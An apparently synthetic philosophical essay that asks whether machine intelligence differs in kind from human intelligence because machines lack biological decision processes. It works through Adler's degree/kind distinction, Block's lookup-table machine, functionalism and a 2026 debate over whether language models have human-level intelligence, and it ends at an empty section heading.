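# Whether machine intelligence differs in kind from human intelligence because machines lack biological decision processes

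## The argument and what a difference in kind would be

People make decisions with brains and bodies, while computers make them by calculation, usually on electronic chips. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes machine intelligence a different kind of thing from human intelligence or only a stronger or weaker version of it. The question matters in practice because banks, employers and public offices now leave some decisions to machines. One view is that the two differ in kind even when a person and a machine answer the same question in the same way.

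Suppose a woman asks her bank for a five-year loan of 20,000. Her file shows an income of 2,400 a month after tax, payments of 900 a month on older debts, eight months in her present job and two missed card payments. A loan officer reads the file, feels uneasy about the short time in the job, remembers a borrower with a similar record who stopped paying, and refuses. At a second bank, a program takes the same file, multiplies each entry by a weight that statisticians worked out from past loans, and adds up the results. The total corresponds to a 14 per cent chance of default, which is above the bank's limit of 10 per cent, so the program refuses too. The woman receives much the same letter from both banks.

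The refusal is the *output*, which is what a system says or does in response to an input. The *decision process* is the sequence of internal steps that leads from the input to the output, and it differs between the two banks. The officer's is a *biological decision process*, carried out by a living nervous system and shaped by bodily states, emotion and the need to stay alive. The program runs on silicon chips. Philosophers call the physical material that carries out a process its *substrate*.

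The argument for a difference in kind starts from cases like this one.

1. Human beings reach decisions by biological decision processes.
2. Machines lack biological decision processes.
3. The same output can come from different decision processes, so matching outputs do not show that two systems have the same kind of intelligence.
4. Intelligence is classified at least partly by decision process, and the biological part of the process is among the parts that matter.

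The conclusion is that machine intelligence differs in kind from human intelligence. Many who accept it infer that deference to machines raises ethical problems that deference to people does not. *Deference* here means adopting another's decision because it is theirs, without working through the reasons oneself.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny for present machines, but they only show that the processes differ. Loaves baked in gas and electric ovens also come from different processes, yet they are the same kind of bread. Premise 3 rules out the reply that the intelligence must be the same because the refusals match, but it gives no reason to think the intelligence is different. The case for a difference in kind therefore rests almost entirely on premise 4, which combines two claims that a person could accept or reject separately. The first is that process matters at all, which the philosopher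 Ned Block calls psychologism. The second is that biology matters, which draws support from biological naturalism, the view that consciousness, and on some versions understanding, depends on properties of living things.

The ethical step also needs its own premise. A thermometer differs in kind from a nurse's hand on a forehead, but a doctor who relies on the thermometer wrongs nobody. Anyone who takes the ethical step has to explain what about the difference matters to the people the decision affects.

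### Turing's objection and his reply

A version of the worry appeared at the start of the modern discussion of thinking machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Typing hides voices and faces, because Turing wanted to draw a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh.

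Turing also saw that the game might be unfair to the machine. A man who pretended to be a computer would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might fail in the same way because its thinking, though it deserves the name, is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but he replied that it need not trouble us if somebody can build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Ned Block reads Turing as giving up the idea that a thinking thing must be able to pass, while keeping the idea that anything that passes thinks.

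The reply deals with a thinking machine that fails the game, so it doesn't help against the argument from biology, which concerns a machine that passes. One of Turing's sample exchanges shows why. The witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and then answers 105,621, which is a hundred too low. A machine that plays well has to produce delays and mistakes like these, and the better it does so, the less its typed answers reveal about how it adds. Turing's wording even allows for very different forms of thinking, but he did not discuss whether "very different" could amount to different in kind.

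### Degree and kind

The phrase "difference in kind" comes from a dispute about animals. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference in mind between human beings and the higher animals, great as it is, is "one of degree and not of kind". The American philosopher Mortimer Adler tried, in a series of lectures and a book, *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), to establish what a person who makes a claim like Darwin's must also accept.

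Two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it, as one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks altogether, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates have none. Both examples come from Adler (2020), in *Intellect*, a reprint of a chapter he wrote some twenty years after the book. He adds that a single such property is enough for a difference in kind. Finding more makes us surer of the difference but doesn't make it greater. Things that differ in kind can still differ in degree in many other respects.

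Some differences in kind are only apparent. Adler (1966), in *The Continuity of Nature*, illustrated this with the rainbow, whose colours shade into one another along a continuous range of wavelengths. If someone blacks out a few bands, the remaining colours look like separate kinds, but restoring the bands restores the series. On Adler's reading of Darwin, living species likewise look like distinct kinds because the varieties that once connected them have died out. A difference in kind is real when no intermediate is possible, as with odd and even whole numbers.

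Real differences in kind divide again, into superficial and radical. Adler's example of a superficial one is water. We can walk on it when it is frozen, swim in it when it is liquid and inhale it as vapour, and yet the molecules are the same throughout and only their motion varies. Judith Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a conference paper on Adler's book, put the definition into symbols, and in a simplified form it runs:

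- *x* and *y* differ in kind with respect to a property *Q* if *x* has *Q* and *y* does not.
- The difference is superficial if there is some graded property *P* with a threshold *t*, the values *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*) fall on opposite sides of *t*, and this explains why *x* has *Q* and *y* lacks it.
- The difference is radical if no threshold of this sort adequately explains it.

For ice and liquid water, *Q* is rigidity, *P* is the motion of the molecules and *t* is the melting point.

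Adler hesitated to give any example of a radical difference in kind from inanimate nature or from living things below human beings, because he was fairly confident that somebody would find an underlying difference in degree. His one candidate was human conceptual thought, and in *Man and Machine*, Adler (1966) argued that whether this difference is radical depends on the brain's role. If brain action fully explains conceptual thought, human beings differ from other animals only superficially. If the brain is necessary but not sufficient, so that an explanation has to add something immaterial, the difference is radical.

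Adler proposed using Turing's game to test Descartes's seventeenth-century argument that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it. *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (Adler, 2007), a reprint of a lecture from August 1967, holds that if a machine of wires and transistors passed, it would prove that matter can think, which would make the human difference superficial. Repeated failure would only make the opposite view more probable. Adler expected an answer within fifty to a hundred and fifty years.

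Emmanuel Pothos and Widdows (2025) write in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that chatbots can use language apparently as well as people do. By Adler's rule, that is strong evidence that the difference between machine and human intelligence is superficial. But Adler's rule infers conceptual thought from conversation, and premise 3 forbids inferring process from output. A defender of the biological argument therefore cannot rely on Adler's test, whatever its result. The defender also does not need a radical difference in Adler's sense. Brains and chips are both matter, and the defender's claim is that living matter has some relevant property that chips lack.

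It is uncertain whether even this difference rules out intermediates. A device built half from cultured neurons and half from chips would seem to have an intermediate substrate. A robot that has to find a charger before its battery dies has something a little like a need to keep going, though no part of it is alive. If a continuous series of such devices is possible, then the gap between a loan officer and a loan program exists because nobody has built the devices in between.

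### What the classification is for

Economos pointed out that Adler's definitions also count too many differences as differences in kind. Under them, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and every physical object differs radically in kind from every other, because no two objects share a position in space and time. She proposed restricting the properties that count as relevant. The definitions cannot supply that restriction, so it has to come from the purpose of the person classifying.

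Flight is the usual comparison. A bird and an airliner both stay up because air flowing past their wings pushes them upwards, so someone who studies lift will see them as doing the same thing at different speeds and weights. Someone who studies propulsion will separate them, because the bird beats its wings and the airliner has engines. But this distinction isn't sharp, since a gliding albatross holds its wings almost still and engineers have built small aircraft that flap. One could also say that a fixed wing has a stroke of zero, which redescribes lacking a property as having the smallest possible amount of it. An air traffic controller may treat both as hazards on a runway, while a vet will separate them because only the bird is alive, however similar their lift.

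A chemist identifying a substance counts ice and water as one kind, while a ship's captain counts them as two. The difference is superficial in Adler's sense, which means only that a difference in degree explains the difference in kind. It still matters to the captain, and a superficial difference between human and machine intelligence could likewise matter a great deal to the people it affects.

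Researchers who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether a difference is one of kind. Pothos and Widdows think the most distinctive human achievements require invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, as well as language. They argue that other animals have the first four to some extent and lack only complex language, so human intelligence does not differ in quality from that of many other species. Adler drew the opposite conclusion from the same exception, because on his definition one missing property is enough. He was looking for a line between persons and things, while Pothos and Widdows are asking what sort of mind could produce a symphony or a scientific theory.

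The loan decision can also be classified in more than one way. The bank's risk department wants to know how often each method identifies borrowers who will default, and for that purpose the officer and the program differ in degree. A neuroscientist will readily put them in different kinds. The applicant may care most about whether she can explain the missed payments to someone who might then change their mind. Whether the program entirely lacks the ability to reconsider after an explanation depends on how the bank has set it up. Premise 4 needs a purpose for which biology is relevant, and a reason to think we have that purpose when we call something intelligent.

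### Where a process differs

"Different process" is also vague. The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to make it exact in *Vision* (1982). He held that to understand a system that handles information, we have to describe it at three levels. The first is the task, meaning what the system works out and why. The second is the algorithm, meaning the steps it goes through and how it represents the information. The third is the physical implementation, meaning the material parts that carry out the steps.

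Block describes one algorithm for multiplying two numbers that uses nothing harder than addition. To multiply 13 by 5, it starts with an answer of 0 and a counter set to 5. It then adds 13 to the answer, subtracts 1 from the counter, and repeats these steps until the counter reaches 0. The answer goes from 0 to 13, 26, 39, 52 and finally 65.

Another algorithm works by doubling. To multiply 13 by 5, it breaks 5 into 4 + 1, doubles 13 to get 26, doubles again to get 52 (which is 4 × 13), and adds the remaining 13. The result is again 65, but the steps are different. With larger numbers, the amount of work differs too. Computing 13 × 1,000 takes a thousand additions by repeated addition, but only nine doublings and five additions by doubling. Someone could often tell the methods apart by timing the machine, without opening it.

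Either algorithm can run on quite different hardware. Computers do arithmetic with gates, small devices that turn simple signals into others. An AND gate outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Block describes one built from switches and an electromagnet, and another built from a cat and three mice. The cat strains at its leash hard enough to lift a small door only when it sees two mice at once, and the open door lets the third mouse reach its cheese. The two gates are equivalent for computing. Turing had similarly argued that the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers is a very superficial similarity, and that real similarities should be sought in how the two systems function. He pointed out that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer was entirely mechanical.

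This is *multiple realization*, in which different physical structures can carry out the same capacity. *Functionalism* defines a mental state by its causal role, not by the material that fills the role, and so implies that multiple realization is possible for minds in general. Block applies a related distinction to intelligence. Water is a structural kind because its composition makes it water. A mousetrap is a functional kind because it can be made of wood, wire or plastic as long as it catches mice. Block thinks intelligence is "no doubt a functional kind". If he is right, a difference in substrate alone cannot make two intelligences different in kind, although a difference in algorithm still might.

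The bank officer and the program use different algorithms, since the officer remembers a past borrower while the program multiplies by a weight. They also differ in implementation, and their tasks may differ as well. The program estimates the chance of default, while the officer may also be trying to be fair or to avoid trouble with the manager.

Now suppose the manager hands the officer the program's list of weights and tells her to do the sums on paper. Turing explained digital computers by comparing them to a clerk like this, who follows a rule book and has no authority to depart from it. The officer and the program now follow the same algorithm and differ only in substrate. If the refusal she works out on paper is still a different kind of decision from the program's, then living tissue makes the difference. Many people would say instead that she has stopped deciding and started calculating,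 which suggests that they valued something about the steps she took in her earlier decision.

Premise 4 therefore has two readings. Biology may matter because it adds steps to the algorithm, such as a feeling of unease that makes the officer look at the file again. A machine might one day carry out those steps too, so premise 2 would describe only present machines and could stop being true. Or biology may matter as implementation, so that the same steps in silicon would still fall short. Premise 2 would then hold for anything made of chips, but the defender would have to explain why material matters for intelligence when it doesn't matter for multiplication. The defender could reply that intelligence is less like multiplication than like rain, since a simulated storm makes nothing wet, but whether intelligence is like rain in this respect is the point in dispute.

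### How a language model produces an answer

Language models, the machines that have made the question pressing, are more complicated than a loan formula. A *language model* is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that engineers train to predict text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts each weight slightly to make the token that came next in the original text more probable, and repeats this over enormous quantities of writing. In symbols, training reduces the sum of −log *p*(next token | tokens so far), which is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that followed. Developers then usually train the model further, on examples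 of good answers and on scores from human raters or automatic checks, to make the preferred kinds of answers more probable. To produce text, the system computes the probabilities, picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many recent models produce a long stretch of working in this way before they answer.

A language model given the woman's file could output a refusal and a courteous letter of reasons, one token after another. Engineers specified the network and the training procedure, and training produced the weights the network uses to compute its output, but nobody wrote down the steps that lead from the file to the refusal. Turing allowed for this in 1950, when he wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works even though its makers cannot satisfactorily describe how.

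The word "neural" should not settle whether artificial networks and brains differ in kind. Eric Dietrich, Fields and colleagues point out in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (2024) that there is still no convincing evidence that networks of living neurons use back-propagation, the method by which artificial networks calculate how to adjust each weight, though some other models of the brain may approximate it. Block notes that the weights in typical artificial networks can switch between positive and negative, whereas connections between neurons cannot switch between exciting and inhibiting. Both differences concern how the network learns and would remain if someone ran the artificial network on living cells.

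### Intelligence, consciousness and moral status

The argument appeals partly because it conflates intelligence, consciousness and moral status, though a being can have one without the others. *Intelligence*, as Block uses the word, is a capacity for activities such as solving mathematical problems, deciding whether to go to graduate school and figuring out how spaghetti is made. *Consciousness* means having experiences, such as the pain of a toothache, and a spreadsheet presumably has none. A being has *moral status* if others owe it consideration for its own sake.

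Dietrich and colleagues object that researchers often conflate human intelligence with the rest of human psychology, including motivation and emotion. This matters for premise 4 because if a definition of intelligence already includes hunger, fear and a body to feel them with, machines lack human intelligence by definition, and the premise is no longer an empirical claim. The same problem arises if the definition includes consciousness. Dietrich and colleagues say it is highly controversial whether intelligence requires consciousness, and they reject any claim made in advance of evidence that AI systems must be conscious or cannot be. Pothos and Widdows identify the present limits of chatbots as their lack of a body and their apparent lack of awareness. That supports a difference in kind of intelligence only if awareness is part of intelligence or necessary for it.

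Philosophers disagree about what confers moral status. Adler reports that Wilfrid Sellars, Michael Scriven and J. J. C. Smart would have counted a robot as a person if it could converse in ordinary language. Adler himself held that a person needs free choice, which he thought no purely material thing could have. Dietrich and colleagues focus on suffering. They argue that a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death, so they think it immoral to build one out of curiosity.

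Adler warned that if human beings differ from animals only in degree, nothing in principle would stop an elite from treating less able people as people now treat cattle. This argument works only if moral status rises with ability. If moral status comes from the capacity to suffer, less able people lose none of it, and people have to justify how they treat cattle. So establishing whether a difference is one of degree or kind does not settle who matters morally or how much.

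The ethics of deferring to a program is also a separate matter. The woman at the bank can ask whether the bank treated her properly without knowing whether the program is conscious or has rights. Any complaint she has is against the people who chose to go by the program's answer.

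## When the same answer comes from different processes

The loan officer and the program both refused one woman's loan, but they reached that answer by different processes. That is enough for premise 3, but it doesn't tell us whether they would agree about the next applicant. If they would not, we could tell them apart by their behaviour without examining their processes. A harder case is a pair of systems that would both give sensible answers to every question anyone might ask. If one could be intelligent and the other not, then the first half of premise 4 is true, and process is part of what makes something intelligent.

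Block (1981) argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that one system could be intelligent and another not, even if the two match in what they do, what they can do and what they would have done if asked other things. He defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means roughly "having thought or reason", so a slow pupil still counts as intelligent.

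### The definition Block set out to refute

Block argues against behaviourists, who define intelligence by outward behaviour alone. He first improves their definition, because a counterexample to a careless version would prove little.

Counting a system as intelligent whenever it passes Turing's game is careless, because it makes intelligence depend on how gullible the judges are. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so a user who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" got one of its stock replies about fathers. This took about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. Judges can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

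Block therefore removes the judge. He grants, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without already assuming what intelligence is. He also requires only a capacity to reply sensibly, where an earlier version of the definition required a disposition. A system has the disposition if it would in fact reply sensibly when questioned, so a paralysed person or a prisoner who plays dumb may lack it. Both still have the capacity, because they would reply sensibly if their bodies or motives were different. Under the revised definition, which Block calls the neo-Turing Test conception, a system is intelligent if it can keep replying sensibly to any series of remarks. Strictly, he says, this covers only conversational intelligence.

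This definition survives an objection that damaged behaviourism about pain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain and never show it, and a perfect actor could behave as if in pain without feeling any. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, so Block needed a different kind of counterexample.

### A machine that looks up its replies

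Two parties typing to each other for an hour can produce only a finite number of exchanges, because anyone can type only a finite number of strings of letters in that time. Block imagines a large, clever and well-funded team that lists every exchange in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. It then records the list on tape and connects the tape to a simple searching device.

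Suppose an interrogator types "Do you like rain?" The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, perhaps "Only from indoors." The interrogator types "Why?" The machine now keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It repeats this process until the hour-long conversation ends. Throughout, it only compares strings of letters and chooses among the matches.

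The machine replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, so it has the capacity that the definition requires. Block thinks it nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the only intelligence it exhibits is the team's. If he is right, the capacity isn't enough for intelligence. He extends the argument to behaviour in general by imagining eyes that work like film cameras and send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. If each picture has a fixed number of dots, the number of possible picture sequences in a given time is finite, so a team could in principle list a suitable movement for each sequence. A robot with that list would act as sensibly as a person in every situation. Block concludes that no behavioural capacity guarantees intelligence, and that what the machine lacks must be something in its internal processing.

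Block's argument depends on the judgment that the machine is unintelligent. He supports it with a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with the black pieces against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so in effect they play each other. He seems a genius until we learn his method. Copying is only part of the problem for Block, who says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come about by a cosmic accident, with no clever team behind them, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort.

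Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence rather than its programmers', just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents did a great deal to produce it. When the lookup machine makes a pun, by contrast, some member of the team had already thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation.

### The size of the list

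The list would be enormous even for a short exchange. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words and an exchange of 100 words, there are 20,000 possibilities for each of the hundred places:

20,000^100 = 2^100 × 10^400 ≈ 1.3 × 10^430.

Nearly all of these strings are nonsense, and the team would have to strike them out. Even on the very restrictive assumption that only ten words could sensibly come next at any point, 10^100 strings of a hundred words would remain. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. People can speak a hundred words in less than a minute, and for an hour's test, Block uses a figure of 10^1500.

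The team could reduce waste by arranging the conversations as a branching tree and storing just one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's words multiplied the possibilities. If the interrogator contributes 50 of the 100 words, with ten options for each, the tree has about 10^50 branches, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Block also suggests limiting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words and would reduce the original 10^430 to about 10^293. Neither change stops the growth, because each word the interrogator adds still multiplies the total.

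The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used the point about size to defend behavioural tests. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculated how long a test such a machine could pass, given the physical limits on how much information can be stored and transmitted in space and time. He summarised the answer in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) as no more than a few seconds.

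Block had replied in advance that his machine only has to be logically possible. One conceivable case of a capacity without intelligence refutes the claim that intelligence simply is that capacity, even if no one could build the machine. I think this reply succeeds against a definition of intelligence. But it doesn't show that a real machine that converses well for an hour might be a lookup machine, and Shieber's calculation shows that it could not be.

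A defender of the test could add the point about size to the definition by requiring that a system reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block reports that Daniel Dennett favoured such an amendment. Block answers that the amendment concedes his own point, because it places a condition on internal processing. Shieber accepts that there may be extra conditions, but argues that a behavioural test can show with overwhelming probability, though not with logical certainty, whether a system meets them.

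The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with a trillion weights holds about 10^12 numbers, far too few to store a list of 10^50 replies, so it must construct many of its replies from something more compact. That doesn't make it intelligent, because a model of this size could still rely on a very good set of tricks. Block mentions a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and he thinks it might do as well as most people, because people get bored and misread things.

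### Whether the table might think after all

The computer scientist Drew McDermott disputed the judgment that the machine is stupid. He asked where the table would come from if no team of intelligent people wrote it. If scientists had a computer model of a human mind that we were willing to call intelligent, an automatic procedure could work out the model's reply to every possible conversation and store the results, much as a programmer speeds up a calculation by tabulating it in advance. The table would then be a faster version of the same program, and McDermott thought nobody could dismiss out of hand the idea that it had the same mental states as the model.

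The comparison with tabulation can also support Block. A printed table of products came from multiplication, but a pupil who looks up 13 × 5 in it does not multiply. Any thinking the model did happened while the procedure was filling in the table, and only the results are left when someone asks a question. McDermott's argument works if turning a program into a table preserves whatever made the program intelligent. Block can deny this, because the change removes every step between question and answer. Neither can prove his case without explaining which steps matter for intelligence.

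In 2005, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that the machine is unintelligent but argued that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism. Perhaps we call the machine stupid because its talk isn't connected to perception or action. It can print "It is raining" but can't look out of the window, and if someone typed that the building was on fire, it would produce a fitting reply but do nothing else.

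Block's robot is meant to answer this version of the objection. It looks up its movements as well as its sentences, so it would leave the burning building. The behaviourist must then either name a behaviour the robot lacks or call it intelligent. The robot still seems to me like a very large music box, but this intuition shouldn't carry much weight alone, because such an object is so far outside our experience.

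### The Martians

Block guards against reading his argument as a case against everything that thinks differently from us. Near the start of his paper, before he introduces the machine, he imagines Martians whose behaviour we cannot distinguish from human behaviour. We and the Martians learn each other's languages, trade, contribute to each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Psychologists from the two planets then compare findings and discover that the underlying mechanisms are very different. They find it natural to describe humans and Martians as if two groups of engineers had designed them and had made a series of different choices.

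Block illustrates such a choice with a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences. Its engineers could give it rules that work directly on the English. It would then need one rule to get from "Ann gave Ben a book" to "Ben has a book" and another to reach the same conclusion from "Ben received a book from Ann". Or they could have the machine translate both sentences into a single formula, such as GAVE(Ann, book, Ben), in an artificial language that displays logical form. One rule would then cover both sentences, but the machine would have to translate them first. Block supposes that human brains use one method and Martian brains use the other. He asks whether we should conclude that Martians are not intelligent, answers "Obviously not!", and calls the contrary view crude human chauvinism.

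Psychologism is consistent with the Martians being intelligent, because Block claims only that at least one kind of processing never produces intelligent behaviour. He doesn't require the human kind, so a machine could differ from us as much as a Martian does and still be intelligent. By Adler's rule, the Martians might even differ from us in kind, since they use a method of inference that we lack, but that difference would not count against their intelligence.

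Block is less clear about what separates the Martians from the lookup machine. He says the machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, which may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he admits he wishes he could say more. He thinks he doesn't need to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a better one.

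But his later examples make the gap a bigger problem. One is a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the paths of all the elementary particles in your body. Block suspects that this computer isn't intelligent either, though its processing is complex, and he concedes that his argument is incomplete. In a footnote on a related device, he suggests that the device doesn't qualify because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. Applied strictly, that test might also exclude the Martians, who differ from us only as one sound design differs from another. The Martian example shows that processing can differ somewhat from ours and still be intelligent, but it doesn't show by how much.

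### Two reasons to look inside

People who say that process matters may be making either of two claims. The *constitutive claim*, which is Block's psychologism, is that process is part of what intelligence is, so two systems could match in every possible answer and still differ in intelligence. The *evidential claim* is that process matters because it helps us predict answers in cases that nobody has tested. A behaviourist has to reject the constitutive claim but can accept the evidential one, because the neo-Turing definition requires sensible replies to any remark and a tester can only try a few.

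Two functions show how process can be evidence:

f(n) = n

g(n) = n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

For every whole number from 1 to 5, one of the brackets in g is zero, so the product is zero and g gives the same value as f. At n = 6 the product is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, so f gives 6 and g gives 126. At n = 7 the values are 7 and 727. Someone who tested two sealed boxes only on the numbers from 1 to 5 would have no reason to expect them ever to disagree. Extra tests help only up to a point, because although a test at 6 exposes g, multiplying the product by (n − 6) gives another function that passes this test too and first differs from f at 7. Someone who could open the boxes and read the formulas would see where the functions differ without testing anything.

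However, different processes need not lead to different answers. Multiplying by repeated addition and multiplying by doubling always give the same product, so knowing which method a machine uses doesn't help us predict its results. To use a difference in process as evidence, we have to know which answers it will affect. The evidential claim also cannot support Block's verdict on the lookup machine, since that machine gives no bad answers within the hour.

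A common view is that language models only *interpolate*, meaning that they fill in between the cases they were trained on, and fail when they have to go beyond them. One commenter in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, said there were strong theoretical reasons to believe this. Another answered that the distinction is hard to apply outside toy examples. The number 6 clearly lies outside the range from 1 to 5, but texts vary in so many respects that almost any new text lies outside the range of earlier ones in some respect, so nearly everything a model does with text counts as going beyond its training. The second commenter preferred to ask which procedures a network has learned, and whether experimenters can confirm them by changing its internal states.

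A bank needs only the evidential claim. Even if its program has matched its officers' decisions on ten thousand ordinary files, the bank will still want to know how the program would treat an applicant who has just returned from ten years abroad. It may be able to find out by examining the program's weights, without deciding whether the program thinks.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

The two claims became mixed up in a dispute that began in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that we never look inside other people's heads to check for understanding. According to the extracts in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy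 news site Daily Nous, they say that we infer understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and that we should do the same for machines.

Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson described in an article for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third. Johnson also mentions a 2025 experiment by other researchers at their university, in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual people.

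The ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks fails as a definition for Block's reason, since an ideal lookup machine would have it for every task that someone can set and answer by keyboard. Chen and his co-authors exclude pocket calculators because calculators do only one thing, but that does not exclude a lookup machine with such a wide range. The argument is stronger if it treats the ability as evidence of how a system works. No real machine could store the full list of answers, so a system that handles a wide range of unfamiliar problems is probably using a method that needs less storage, and it may be reasoning in a general way. How likely that is depends on what else could explain the same behaviour, which is the question their critics take up.

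### Whether a known mechanism explains the behaviour

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* in April, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison with people. He argues that we attribute intelligence to other people because we have no rival explanation of what they do, whereas we already have one for language models. Engineers built them, and they work by statistical optimisation of the next token, which he considers enough to explain their behaviour without assuming understanding. To establish that a system has general intelligence, he argues, someone would have to show that its known mechanism cannot fully account for its cognitive behaviour.

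This kind of reasoning works for the lookup machine. Once we know how it finds its replies, we stop thinking that it worked anything out. But "predicting the next token" describes what training rewards, not the steps the finished network takes. Suppose, for example, that engineers train a program to return the number it receives, using the numbers from 1 to 5 as examples and penalising every error. A program that computes f and a program that computes g would both have a penalty of zero. The engineers know their objective exactly, but it doesn't explain why one of the programs answers 126 when it receives a 6. They have to look at what that program computes to find out.

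Human evolution is a similar case. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, which partly explains why people have brains that can learn arithmetic. This doesn't explain how a child adds 7 and 5, and nobody concludes from this evolutionary history that the child isn't really adding.

Vannacci adds in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer statement in Italian, that complexity does not make a system mysterious. He has a point, since engineers can read every weight in a network and repeat every calculation, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. But a complete record of the arithmetic would explain the output just as a complete record of someone's nerve cells would explain what the person said. If we had such a record of a person, we would not conclude that the person had stopped thinking. Vannacci's test requires behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully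 explain, so any physical system would fail once scientists understood it well enough.

A description of the network's learned steps would help his case if it showed them to be as empty as the lookup machine's, but that description is mostly missing. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the original article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" and that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Without such an account, Bergen and his colleagues can't show that the steps amount to reasoning either.

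In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) faults Chen and his co-authors for treating the matter as a contest between explanations. He compares computers to the magicians Penn and Teller, who we know only simulate magic, however good the show, because they use sleight of hand. Feser says we know in the same way that computers only simulate intelligence, because their methods respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. In drawing this analogy, he assumes what he has to prove. Real magic by definition does not use ordinary means, but whether intelligence can use computation is disputed. His claim about symbols needs a separate argument. He borrows its terms from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language.

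### Like outputs and unlike processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of another reply in *Nature*, object that similar behaviour can come from fundamentally different processes. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't, and then did the same with photographs they had never seen. This result doesn't show that pigeons can form abstractions or reason flexibly beyond that training. The three writers also cite a comparison in which models often matched people's judgments of news sources but relied on different criteria.

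Quattrociocchi and his colleagues are right that similar behaviour can come from different processes, but this is also true of the Martians, who are intelligent. They need the further claim that the models' processes lack something that general intelligence requires. To support it, they turn to the original definitions of artificial general intelligence, which required reliable success in achieving goals across many environments, including new ones. A Martian could meet this behavioural standard, and so could Block's robot. So although they criticise behaviourism, their objection relies on the evidential claim. They expect the different processes to show up as failures, and they name the failures they expect.

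The criticism that current models struggle with long-horizon reasoning is out of date as a general statement about 2026, at least for the kind of work tested by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a May 2026 estimate of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as far as METR's present tasks can measure reliably.

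The critics also discounted correct proofs of isolated open problems, some from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, because the models had mainly searched and recombined existing techniques. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a single unpublished model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with proofs that a computer can check. The results can no longer be called isolated, but we can't tell from the number of manuscripts how many contain a new method, and those without a formal proof may contain errors.

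The critics' complaint that models depend on people to set tasks and correct results has held up better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. The trial was small, but the judgment it tested is close to what the critics meant by evaluation. The critics also say that models lack persistent goals. Chen and his co-authors largely concede this but answer that an oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent. No later result can settle that disagreement, because it is about what "intelligent" should mean.

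### Where a system came from

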